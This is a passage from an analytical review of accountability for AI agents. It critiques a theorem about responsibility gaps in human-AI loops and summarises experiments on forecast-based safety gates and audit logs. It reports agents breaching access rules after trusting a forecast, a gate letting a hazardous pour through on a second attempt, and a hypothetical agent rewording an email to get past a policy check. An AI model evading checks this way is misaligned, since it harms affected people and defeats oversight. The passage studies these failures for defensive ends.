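where E stands for the average over all situations and Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two tend to fail in the same ones. Suppose that an agent proposes a harmful action in 10 per cent of cases and the simulator misses harm at an average rate of 10 per cent. If the difficult cases for one are unrelated to the difficult cases for the other, 1 per cent of cases will end in an undetected harmful action. If the same tenth of cases defeats both of them every time, the figure is 10 per cent and the simulator catches nothing. Ghanem expects models that share training data or a common ancestor to fail together more often, and cites experiments in which programs written by separate coding agents did so. Ghanem treats the broader claim, that models which build, defend and attack software all share their blind spots, as a hypothesis. A company that runs the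 agent and the simulator on the same model has some reason to doubt a reassuring forecast, and so a weaker excuse for relying on it.

False alarms also make it harder to assign responsibility. If a gate had interrupted safe work as often as DreamGuard did on an unfamiliar benchmark, its user could argue with some justification that the warning before an accident looked like the earlier false alarms.

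Finally, a person may read a correct forecast and be unable to act on it. Before turning to machines that learn, Matthias describes a technician who steers a Mars vehicle by radio with a 20-minute delay. If the vehicle drives into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody would hold the technician responsible. A forecast that reached Earth after the vehicle had fallen would not change that. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) concludes that accountability must rest with at least one party who has both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome. Staff who receive forecasts but have no stop button may understand the outcome but cannot control it. The forecasts also leave a record that they knew, which makes it easier to blame them for something they could not prevent.

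### A theorem about feedback loops

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) makes a much stronger claim than Matthias. It presents a mathematical proof that when people and sufficiently autonomous agents influence each other in a loop, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can satisfy four reasonable conditions. It adds that better audits cannot solve the problem.

The four conditions, or axioms, concern the share of responsibility *ρ*ᵢ that each party *i* bears for an outcome:

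- Attributability: a party can bear a share only if it had some causal effect on the outcome.
- Foreseeability Bound: a party's share cannot exceed *κ*ᵢ, the probability of the outcome given what the party did and what it knew at the time. In symbols, *ρ*ᵢ ≤ *κ*ᵢ.
- Non-Vacuity: at least one party's share must reach a minimum, *τ*, so that responsibility does not dissolve into negligible fractions.
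- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital's diagnostic model informs a second model that recommends treatments, a physician reviews the recommendations, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic model. Each member reacts to the others, so none can predict the result without predicting how the rest will respond. If officials review an AI system's output and nothing they do returns to the system before the decision, there is no loop and the theorem does not apply.

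Tibebu and Shemtaga measure two kinds of autonomy, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent takes an action outside the set its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is 1 − *I*/*H*, where *H* is the amount of uncertainty in the agent's beliefs and *I* is how much knowing the supervisor's beliefs would reduce it. It is 0 if the agent's beliefs follow entirely from the supervisor's and 1 if they have no connection with them. The product of the two kinds of autonomy is the fraction of the agent's behaviour that is both its own and hidden from others. The theorem uses Λ, the lowest such product among the AI agents in the loop.

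The proof concerns an outcome that only the *n* members of the loop can affect. By Attributability, only they can bear responsibility for it. By a lemma, no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, so by the Foreseeability Bound no member's share of responsibility can exceed 1 − Λ. The shares together therefore cannot exceed *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible if *n*(1 − Λ) is less than 1, or equivalently if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the Accountability Horizon. The contradiction does not depend on Non-Vacuity, as they acknowledge.

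### A loop of three

Suppose the company splits its deletion job between two agents. One selects accounts, the other deletes them and reports back, and the employee adjusts the instructions after each report. The loop has three members, so the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. If each agent has executive and epistemic autonomy of 0.9, the product for each is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is over the threshold. Each member can bear at most 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 of the responsibility. Together the three can bear at most 0.57, which leaves at least 0.43 that no one bears.

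The examples in the paper are less extreme. In the hospital, the lowest product is 0.175, so each member could bear up to 0.825 and there is no shortfall. A group of trading agents scores 0.621, just under the threshold for a loop of three. When Tibebu and Shemtaga raise its autonomy to 0.700, a tenth of the responsibility falls on no one. They chose all these values for illustration. They also generated 3,000 random collectives and found a shortfall exactly where the formula predicts, but they calculated the shortfall with that same formula. As they say, this checks that the model is self-consistent and does not show that it describes real systems.

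The formula has an odd consequence when the number of members changes and Λ stays at 0.81:

| Members of the loop | Threshold | Most they can bear together | Share with no bearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 1.14 | None |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.90 | None |

According to the theorem, the company could remove the obstacle by adding three more members to the loop, but experience with large organisations suggests that adding people makes responsibility harder to assign. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss the "problem of many hands", in which the more people contribute to a result, the more easily each can shift responsibility to others.

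The model also treats software as able to bear responsibility. Of the 0.57 that the loop of three can bear, up to 0.38 belongs to the two agents, which cannot compensate anybody unless someone gives them money. If only people and organisations can be accountable, just the employee's 0.19 remains.

The model leaves out the people and companies that made the loop possible, which matters even more for governance. The proof considers an outcome that nobody outside the loop can affect, and the appendix gets such an outcome by treating the way the loop works as fixed. This excludes the manager who gave the agents permission to delete accounts, the company that deployed them and the provider that built them. All three helped cause the loss in the ordinary sense, because the loop would not have existed without them. Courts and customers would probably turn to them first.

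### Responsibility without foresight

The Foreseeability Bound has consequences that few people would accept. Suppose an employee wipes one of six hard drives at random, knowing that one of them holds the only record of a customer's claim, and the record is lost. The chance of losing it was one in six, so under the axiom the employee can bear at most a sixth of the responsibility. Nobody else did anything, so nobody bears the other five sixths. The four axioms therefore fail even without an autonomous system or a loop, and they will fail whenever one person takes a chance of causing an unlikely harm and the harm occurs.

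The example also casts doubt on the other half of the result, that fair shares always exist below the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga prove this by dividing responsibility in proportion to each party's foresight. That works only if the amounts of foresight add up to at least 1, and in the hard drive example they add up to a sixth. Tibebu and Shemtaga take the minimum of 1 from a theory of legal causation rather than deriving it from their model.

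People usually treat foreseeability as a condition for responsibility, not a measure of how responsible someone is. They ask whether a careful person would have seen the danger. If so, the employee who wiped the drive is fully responsible, even though doing so would probably have caused no harm.

Several familiar kinds of liability also don't use the cap. Under strict liability, a person must pay for certain harms whether or not they could have foreseen them. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs even if the employer is not at fault. Leibo and colleagues describe a Roman precursor of vicarious liability, in which slave owners could give a slave a separate fund, called a *peculium*, to trade with, and were liable for the slave's dealings up to the value of the fund. They propose a digital version, in which agents must have registered capital or insurance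 to cover the damage they cause. They also discuss agents whose owner has died or cannot be identified. Maritime law offers a precedent, since a court can seize and sell a ship when its owner does not appear. None of these requires anyone to calculate how well the owner could have predicted a particular decision.

Joint and several liability makes each of several wrongdoers liable to the victim for the whole of an indivisible loss. If three parties are each liable for 100 per cent, their shares add up to 3, although the victim collects only once. This conflicts with Completeness. Allowing totals above 1 would not by itself resolve the loop of three, because its shares of at most 0.19 each add up to less than 1. Joint liability resolves it because it also removes the cap, making a party liable for the whole loss however little it foresaw. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite the doctrine both as support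 for Completeness and as a precedent for the shared accountability they recommend above the threshold, but it fits the second use much better. They acknowledge that the impossibility depends on assigning responsibility to individuals and disappears if only the group as a whole must have caused the outcome.

Liability law settles who pays, which may be a different question from who is morally responsible. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), also rejects the cap, but on moral grounds. He adapts a well-known example in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen the accident, but it would be appalling for him to tell the parents that it had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened, even if all he can truthfully say is that he did his best. Kiener holds that people are answerable for a harm if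 they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. This differs from strict liability because a driver who took care can still avoid blame and punishment.

Many people can meet Kiener's conditions at the same time. After a fatal crash involving an automated vehicle, its software engineers, testers, compliance staff, alert designers and user might all be answerable. One person's answerability does not reduce another's, so there is no total of 1 to divide. The practical difficulty is then that too many people are responsible, rather than none. In the case of the deleted accounts, the employee, the company, the agent's provider and the simulator's supplier might each owe the claimants an explanation, and stored forecasts would make those explanations easier to check.

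In another paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asks whether people could take responsibility for harm by AI simply by declaring that they do. If a company declared this before deploying an agent, customers would at least have somebody to approach about any harm, whether or not anyone had foreseen it.

### Little information does not mean low probability

The theorem's claim that foresight runs out as autonomy rises depends on the lemma, which limits each member's foresight to 1 − Λ. The lemma's proof fails because a limit on how much information a member can have about the outcome does not imply an equal limit on the probability the member can give to it.

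Suppose a loop ends in a customer complaint 99 times out of 100, almost regardless of what its members do. Anyone who knows this can predict a complaint with 99 per cent confidence without knowing what the agents believe or intend. The outcome has only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. Yet if Λ is 0.81, the lemma implies that no member could give the complaint a probability above 0.19.

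The paper's own appendix contains a better limit. For a supervisor and a single agent, it derives

*κ* ≤ *P* + √(*C*/2),

where *P* is the base rate, meaning how likely the outcome is in general, and *C* is how much the supervisor's knowledge adds. If the supervisor knows nothing more, *C* is zero and the limit is the base rate, 0.99 in this example. The lemma in the main text has no term for the base rate. With the term restored, three members could each bear up to 0.99, and the contradiction disappears.

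The appendix also contains a more direct argument, based on how accurately one member can predict another's action. It counts correct predictions only for the part of the behaviour that is open to others, which is 0.19 when Λ is 0.81, but a blind guess about the hidden part can also be right. If the hidden part is a choice between two equally likely options, a guesser will be correct half the time, and overall accuracy will be 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.595. Three members with that much foresight could bear 1.785 between them, which is more than enough.

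The theorem is therefore not proved as stated. A repaired version might hold for rare, hard-to-predict outcomes, which include many serious accidents. But the hard-drive example shows that the axioms conflict over rare harms even when nobody involved is autonomous in the paper's sense. A company should not use 1 − 1/*n* as a safety limit or cite being above it as an excuse.

### Would sharing the forecast help?

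Even so, the claim about audits is the most direct argument against the idea that records make governance easier. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that transparency, explanations and audits cannot remove the impossibility "at a fixed" level of autonomy. That qualification is essential because they concede in their proof that transparency increases the information a supervisor shares with the agent, which lowers the agent's epistemic autonomy. If the product falls below the threshold, the obstacle is gone. They count this as a reduction in autonomy and not as a success for transparency, but the distinction doesn't matter to a company that wants somebody to be accountable.

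The paper does not discuss forecasts, so this is an inference from its definitions. In the loop of three, executive autonomy is 0.9 and the product of executive and epistemic autonomy must not exceed 2/3, so epistemic autonomy would have to fall from 0.9 to about 0.74. The overlap between the agent's beliefs and the employee's would then have to rise from 10 per cent of the agent's uncertainty to about 26 per cent. An obvious way to increase the overlap is to show the employee what the agent expects to happen before it acts. Doing so for one of the two agents would be enough, since the theorem uses the lowest product in the loop. A gate that blocked actions the employee would not approve would lower executive autonomy instead. If both kinds of autonomy fell to 0.8, the product would be 0.64, which is also below the threshold.

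A forecast that sits unread in a log would change neither number, because it would not change the employee's beliefs. An audit after the harm cannot change what anyone knew when the agent acted, but it can establish who did what and what they could have known. Any division of responsibility requires those facts, on either side of the threshold. Showing the employee a forecast that had no influence on the agent's decision would not help either, because it would reveal little about what the agent was going to do.

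Epistemic autonomy is a flawed measure when a forecast is wrong, because it compares the agent's beliefs with the supervisor's without checking either against the facts. If the agent wrongly predicts that deleting the accounts will harm nobody, and the employee reads the forecast and believes it, their beliefs overlap more and the agent's measured autonomy falls. Under the theorem, the employee can then bear a larger share of the responsibility, although the employee is no better able to foresee the loss of the claims and may be less likely to look for them.

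## Experiments on whether simulations are accurate and heeded

An employee who trusts a wrong forecast may be less careful than one who has no forecast. How often that happens depends on how accurate forecasts are and whether agents act on them. Three research teams tested this in 2026 by withholding forecasts, replacing them with nonsense, or giving agents a simulator that made no mistakes.

### No forecast, optional forecasts and a gate

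Zhao and colleagues compared agents that had no forecasts, agents that could request or ignore forecasts, and agents with a gate modelled on SafePred. The agents ran on four mostly small or mid-sized models: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash, Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. In the main tests, each model also made its own forecasts.

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) supplied the digital tasks. Its benchmark contains 210 ordinary requests in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and legal compliance. Each request comes with tools and records that the agent has no permission to use. An agent loses safety points if it uses a forbidden tool, opens a record outside its task or passes information to someone who should not have it. A separate score measures how much of the task it completed. The safety score does not measure accountability,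 because nobody in the experiment had to explain a breach or compensate anyone for it.

| Model | Safety, no forecast | Safety, optional forecast | Safety, gate | Completion, no forecast | Completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

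The gate raised the safety score of all four models, while optional forecasts lowered it for Qwen and GLM. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues report three scores for Qwen without forecasts, ranging from 76.8 to 78.8, and GLM's drop of 1.9 points is no larger than that 2-point spread. Qwen's drop is less likely to be due to chance, because its score also fell by 5.9 points when Gemini made the forecasts and by 4.8 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did.

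Some agents treated a forecast as permission to act. In one task, an agent that had drafted a compliance report consulted the world model because filing it was irreversible. The forecast predicted no violations, including no access to records outside the task, and the agent filed the report unchanged, but the benchmark recorded a breach of a rule about access to adjacent cases. Agents consulted the world model in 25 to 47 per cent of the digital tasks. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but the share of recorded corrections from unsafe to safe never exceeded 20 per cent.

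Results were mixed on the household tasks, which came from IS-Bench, a simulation of chores such as cleaning a fan. With the gate, the share of tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4 to 33.0 per cent, but GLM's fell from 28.3 to 21.2 per cent. Qwen's and Terra's fell by less than two points, probably too little to be meaningful. Terra never consulted the optional forecasts in these tasks, yet its rate was 5.5 points lower with them available than without them.

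One household episode shows how a gate can fail after it has identified a danger. An agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation did not allow this, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the gate's threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The gate let the agent pour, and the agent failed both the safety check and the task.

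### What the gate costs

In the digital tasks, agents used an average of about 135,000 tokens per task without forecasts and 850,000 with the gate, or 6.3 times as many. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and companies usually pay by the token. In the household tasks, the gate roughly tripled token use. The gate adds so many tokens because the world model has to process the history and the rules again at every check, and the agent has to reason again after every block.

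Checking also takes time. When Lin and colleagues tested SafePred against their own DreamGuard, SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds per check, depending on the benchmark. At that rate, an agent that had 50 actions checked would spend about 6 to 16 minutes waiting. A company could reduce both problems by checking only actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions and payments, but none of the three teams compared that approach with checking every action.

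The gate may also stop useful work. GLM's completion score fell by 8.4 points and Terra's by 4.7. Liu and colleagues multiply an agent's safety score by a weighted mix of its other scores, mainly completion, so an agent scores well only if it is both safe and useful. Multiplying each model's average safety score by its average completion score gives a rough version of this measure. The gate raises it for all four models, though only slightly for Terra, from 65.1 to 66.7. Qwen gains the most, from 64.2 to 70.1.

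### Risks several steps ahead

Forecasts are worst at catching harm that comes later. Zhao and colleagues stopped recorded episodes partway and asked seven models whether a particular later action would break a safety rule. They call the distance to that action the horizon. For example, an agent might inspect an internal report, draft a public summary and then publish a version that contains people's private details. When the agent is about to inspect the report, the breach is at a horizon of three.

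Several models' recall of rule-breaking actions fell sharply after the first step, but their overall accuracy hardly changed because most of the recorded actions were harmless. The models also became worse at naming the rule the agent would break, which would make a stored warning less useful to an investigator. However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model designed to simulate the environments agents work in, kept fairly steady recall when it predicted the later action directly.

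Forecasts get worse the more steps they cover, partly because errors build up. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how small mistakes in one predicted state carry into the next. If a simulator gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets *k* steps in a row right with probability *p*ᵏ.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured *p* for small models they had trained on records from particular environments. One model predicted the next state exactly 99.9 per cent of the time in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, but only 79 per cent of the time in a simulated online shop. Over six steps, the formula gives about 99 per cent for the household and 24 per cent for the shop. Real errors are not independent, and many do no harm, so Li and colleagues also had agents carry out whole tasks inside the trained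 simulator, then repeated the same actions in the real environment. The repeated actions succeeded 96 per cent as often as acting directly in the household, but only 67 per cent as often in the shop. General-purpose models without such training predicted the household's next state correctly only 35 to 77 per cent of the time. A company with a trained simulator of one well-defined system can therefore trust longer forecasts than a company that asks a general-purpose model about the open web.

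A forecaster must also predict what the agent will choose to do next. An agent that is opening an internal report may not yet have decided to publish anything, so failing to warn at that point is a minor failure. A gate that checks every action will check again when the agent tries to publish. Long forecasts matter more when the first action does the damage. For example, if an agent deletes a customer's account, a check is useless a month later when a claims handler needs the record.

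Specialised gates struggle to warn early too. On its own training benchmark, DreamGuard intervened an average of 3.6 steps before the first harmful action. On another benchmark, which covers data leaks and credential abuse, it caught 77 per cent of unsafe episodes but intervened before the first harmful action in only 35 per cent. SafePred caught just 37 per cent of unsafe episodes on DreamGuard's training benchmark, where risk builds gradually, and raised false alarms in 44 per cent of safe ones, though DreamGuard had the advantage of being trained on that benchmark. Chen and colleagues, who built SafePred, acknowledge that such a guard can only be as good as its reasoning and its safety policy.

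### Scrambled and inverted forecasts

To test for decision faithfulness, or whether decisions depend on what a forecast says, Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts before they reached the gate and the agent. In four versions they damaged the explanation by deleting it, garbling its key words, or replacing it with an irrelevant remark or filler of the same length. In a fifth they inverted the forecast, so that harmful actions looked safe and safe actions looked harmful. They also tried replacing the forecast with the result of running the action in a sandbox. These are some of the results for Qwen:

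| What the gate and agent received | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Deliberately inverted forecasts produced the highest safety score. With them, Gemini scored a perfect 100 on safety but 4.7 on completion. This is probably because most of an agent's actions are harmless, so a gate that uses inverted forecasts blocks most of its work. An agent that can't open any files, for example, has no chance to open a forbidden one. Multiplying safety by completion accounts for the lost work. By that measure, Qwen's result drops from 70.1 with normal forecasts to 12.3 with inverted ones. A regulator or customer who sees only a safety score should ask how much work the agent finished.

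All four damaged versions of the forecast kept its yes-or-no judgement of risk, which the gate uses, so the gate could still block risky actions, but the agent was no longer told why. Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from the irrelevant explanations that the safety gains do not depend on faithful use of the forecast. Qwen stayed safe but finished less of its work, which is unsurprising because the judgement kept it within the rules and the explanation probably helped it find acceptable alternatives. Gemini seems to have needed the explanation both to stay safe and to finish its work, since its scores for both fell when the researchers deleted the explanation, garbled it or replaced it with an irrelevant one.

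The sandbox results show how much models could gain from more accurate forecasts. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 with forecasts to 82.4 with sandbox results, and it completed slightly more tasks, so inaccurate forecasts had been lowering its performance. Qwen and GLM did no better with sandbox results than with forecasts and still broke rules, perhaps because the sandbox's safety checks did not cover everything the benchmark penalised.

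### Placebo forecasts

When an agent improves after writing a forecast, the benefit may come from the forecast's content or just from having more text to read. Mu Chen and Zhimei Chen separated these two effects in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, much as a medical trial compares a drug with a placebo. They collected 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld, in which an agent must find household objects and heat, clean or move them. Each decision offered four actions, one of them impossible. A planning program that knew every object's location identified the best action. The agent read a short note about each action, rated the action from 1 to 9, then chose the one with the highest rating.

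Without notes, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 67.7 per cent of the time, and Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B both did so 85.3 per cent of the time. The table gives the change in percentage points with each kind of note:

| Note about each action | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text of the same length | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| The purpose of the action | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| The model's own forecast | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
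| Its own forecasts, attached to the wrong actions | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| The true outcome | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| The true outcome with success and failure reversed | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |

True outcomes in the notes helped the models and false ones hurt, so the models were clearly using the notes. Their own forecasts made almost no difference. In one example, Llama had to examine a CD under a lamp and was already standing at the bin that held it. Without notes, it correctly preferred to pick up the CD. When it simulated walking to the bin, it predicted that it would arrive and find the CD, and it raised its rating of this pointless move from 6.82 to 7.47, which made it the top choice. When given the true outcome, that nothing happens, Llama lowered the rating to 5.04.

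Forecasts helped mostly when they were right about whether an action was possible. Llama predicted success for 86 per cent of the impossible actions. Qwen and Gemma did so for only about a quarter, but the actions they recognised as impossible were mostly ones they would have rated lowest anyway. Ghanem expects the same overlap between a builder and a checker derived from the same earlier model.

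Forecasts from another model can be an exception to this pattern if that model is better at identifying which actions are possible. Llama's accuracy rose by 5.0 points when it was given Qwen's forecasts instead of its own. Qwen's forecasts did not help Gemma, which was already as good as Qwen at identifying possible actions, and Llama's forecasts made both of the larger models less accurate.

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found in a preliminary test that an agent chose better with perfect forecasts than with none, and worse with unreliable ones. The paper proposes showing the agent only forecasts with high confidence, measured as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the world model gave to each token. This would filter out some guesses, but a model can give high probabilities to a forecast about something it has no information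 on.

### Wrong forecasts that still helped

Chen and Chen then had the two larger models play 134 complete games, and this time self-written forecasts helped. Qwen won 109 games (81.3 per cent) when it rated its possible actions without notes and 121 (90.3 per cent) when it wrote a forecast for each action. It won 119 when it had the true outcome of every action. The difference between 121 and 119 is too small to be meaningful, so the forecasts worked about as well as the true outcomes.

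Most of what Qwen predicted was false. When it looked for the missing object where it had forecast, the object was there only 32 per cent of the time. That was still twice the success rate of its first visits to places when it had no notes. The forecasts also helped it keep track of where it had already looked. In one game without them, it searched the same 12 shelves twice and never found the watch it needed.

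Chen and Chen argue that restating what Qwen already knew helped by saving it from searching a long history. Notes that made no predictions and only repeated what Qwen had last seen in each place produced two thirds of the improvement, raising its wins to 117. These notes have an advantage for governance because an auditor can check them against the log of what the agent saw.

Gemma's results are less impressive. It won 95 games when it rated its options without notes and 103 when it rated them with its own forecasts, but it won 104 when it skipped the rating and took its first choice. The forecasts only made up for the harm from the rating step. The experiment also covered a single simulated household and rewarded efficiency instead of safety. Still, it shows that a company cannot assume its agent's forecasts are true just because the agent works better with them.

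### An exact simulator that agents used badly

An exact simulator would be enough if inaccurate forecasts were the only problem. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models a copy of the environment where they could try actions before taking them for real. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole, finding a way through rooms, moving objects with a robot arm and solving a box-pushing puzzle.

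The models differed greatly in how often they used the simulator. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick used it in 99.6 per cent of episodes, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 20.8 per cent and the smallest Qwen model in 6.6 per cent. In a second set of tests, the models answered questions about images and could use a video generator to show what would happen next. Five of the nine used it for fewer than 1 per cent of the questions, and GPT-5 never did. These are older models, but Terra consulted no forecasts in its household tasks, which suggests that some models still make little use of simulations.

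Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of six models by four to eight percentage points and raised GPT-5's by one. On the frozen lake game, where a single wrong step ends play, GPT-5's success rate rose from 77 to 89 per cent.

Qian and colleagues estimate the misuse of simulated outcomes at about 15 per cent. They used GPT-4o to sort the reasons why simulation helped or hurt, and the model's main label matched human judgement in 49 of 60 cases. Some agents misread the result, some kept simulating without making progress, and some used the simulator only to confirm a guess. An agent that has already settled on the wrong answer may ask for a simulation that fits it and become more certain. The researchers suggest that agents simulate several possibilities and compare them.

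Some of the apparent effects of the simulator were random variation. On one set of image questions, GPT-5 answered 6.9 per cent of the questions correctly only when the simulator was available, and another 6.5 per cent correctly only when it was not. GPT-5 never used the simulator, so the simulator cannot have caused either difference.

When the researchers instructed agents to simulate before every action, all nine did worse than they had without a simulator. GPT-5's success rate fell from 47 to 38 per cent and GPT-4o-mini's from 27 to 4 per cent. This is weaker evidence against compulsory simulation than it looks, because each simulation in the published procedure uses up one of at most 15 turns. GPT-4o-mini averaged about 12 simulations in 14 turns, which left it about two turns to act. A company that required simulation would not normally reduce the agent's chances to act in this way,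 although the requirement would still add delay and cost.

### What an auditor can conclude from a stored forecast

Suppose an agent's log shows a forecast of no harm, followed by the deletion of customer accounts. The agent may have relied on the forecast, ignored it, or decided on the deletion first and used the forecast as confirmation. It would help if the log also recorded the action the agent was considering before it saw the forecast. If the agent then did something else, the forecast may have influenced its choice. But Zhao and colleagues found that agents often changed their actions without making them safer, so a change does not show that the agent understood the warning. A better test is to rerun the decision with a different forecast and see whether the agent still deletes the accounts.

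The auditor should also ask what information the simulator had that the agent lacked. A different model does not necessarily have more. When Zhao and colleagues used other models to make the forecasts for Qwen's gate, Qwen's safety score rose over its baselines by 2.7 points with Gemini and 3.7 with DeepSeek, compared with 8.3 when Qwen made the forecasts itself. Llama benefited from Qwen's forecasts because Qwen had more information about which actions were possible. In the case of the deleted accounts, access to the claims system would probably have helped more than a simulator from another supplier.

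The log should also state how far ahead the simulator looked, because a correct one-step forecast of no harm says nothing about later steps.

A gate gives the auditor stronger evidence when it blocks an action than when it allows one. If the log shows that the predicted risk was above the threshold and the gate stopped the deletion, the auditor knows why the accounts survived, even if the written explanation was nonsense. If the predicted risk was below the threshold, the auditor knows only why the gate allowed the deletion, and needs other evidence to learn why the agent chose to delete the accounts rather than archive them.

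## Experiments on reconstructing decisions from records

To rerun a decision with a different forecast, an auditor needs a record of the information the agent had when it decided, and has to trust that nobody has edited that record since. Researchers have studied what such a record must contain, how often a program can find the fault by reading it, and how much more an investigator can learn by rerunning the events.

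### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to reach and work back to the evidence. A full verdict covers what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible and why anyone should believe the record. Each part gives one condition:

| Condition | What an auditor of the deleted accounts would need |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | The deletion command, the list of accounts and the database's reply |
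| Lifecycle coverage | Earlier attempts, blocks, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Every fact that the company's rules mention, such as each account's claim status |
| Responsibility attribution | The chain from the deletion back through the agent to the employee |
| Evidence integrity | Protection against later changes to any of this |

A record can meet four of these conditions and fail the fifth. Suppose a log shows that an agent looked up customer records and then sent an email, but not that a policy check blocked an earlier version or that the agent reworded the email and got a person's approval. Without those entries, an auditor cannot tell a routine email from one that the agent rewrote to get past the check. A missing approval entry may also mean either that nobody approved the email or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers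 at the start and end of each phase may be necessary.

The proof that one missing field can make a rule undecidable compares two sets of facts. *F* contains the facts needed to apply the rule, and *R* contains the facts an auditor can recover from all the relevant entries together. The auditor can decide whether the agent complied only if *R* contains everything in *F*, so an auditor whose log lacks claim status cannot tell whether a deletion broke the rule on open claims. This condition is slightly too strict for rules that an agent can break in more than one way. If the company also forbids deleting accounts with unpaid balances, a record of an unpaid balance proves a violation even when the claim status is missing.

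Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering on four levels. At level 0, people with access can edit the log unnoticed. At level 1, they can add entries but not delete or reorder them. At level 2, the system links entries through hashes, short fingerprints calculated from their contents, so changing one entry breaks the links after it. At level 3, the system also signs entries digitally, and outsiders can verify them without relying on the company. Signing a log only after an incident protects it from then on but doesn't show whether anyone changed it earlier.

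Working prototypes reach different levels. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate called AgenticRei with an append-only log, which would put it at level 1. The log includes a hash of the rules in force, so an auditor can establish which version the gate applied. But it stores attribute names without their values, so in the deletion case it might show that the gate considered claim status but not what the status was.

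### Can companies keep such records?

Nian and colleagues argue that current agent software is unlikely to produce trustworthy records because it has basic security weaknesses. Their scanning tool produced 617 findings in six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and rated 269 of them critical. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a language model.

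This evidence is indirect, since a security hole is not the same as a missing log entry. The 617 findings are also better read as warnings than as confirmed faults, because some may be false alarms. Only 134 fell into the tool's highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version of the tool on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automated sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because the tool had flagged privileges that OpenClaw intentionally gives its extensions.

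The evidence on delay is stronger. A program called Aegis, from members of the same team, intercepts each tool call, checks it against rules, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It signs and links the records as it goes, which puts it at level 3. In tests it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 calls it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of them. SafePred's written forecasts take seconds, so a company that already uses them would hardly notice the extra time for a tamper-evident log. Aegis does not settle who is responsible, because it records which agent made a call but not the whole chain of people and agents who delegated the task.

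Nian and colleagues also tested what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. Their method adds a hidden statistical pattern to each agent's choice of words, which an auditor with the key can use to work out which agent wrote each passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens correctly. In a harder test that stripped out all agent identifiers, it identified the agent 21.5 to 24.5 per cent of the time, against at most 4.2 per cent for other methods. If those figures are simple shares of correct answers, random guessing among four to six agents would do about as well. The company also has to set up the patterns beforehand, and an auditor cannot use them to recover a claim status that nobody wrote down.

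The researchers acknowledge that all this evidence comes from their own tools and that they have not yet fully audited a single system.

### Finding the fault in an ordinary log

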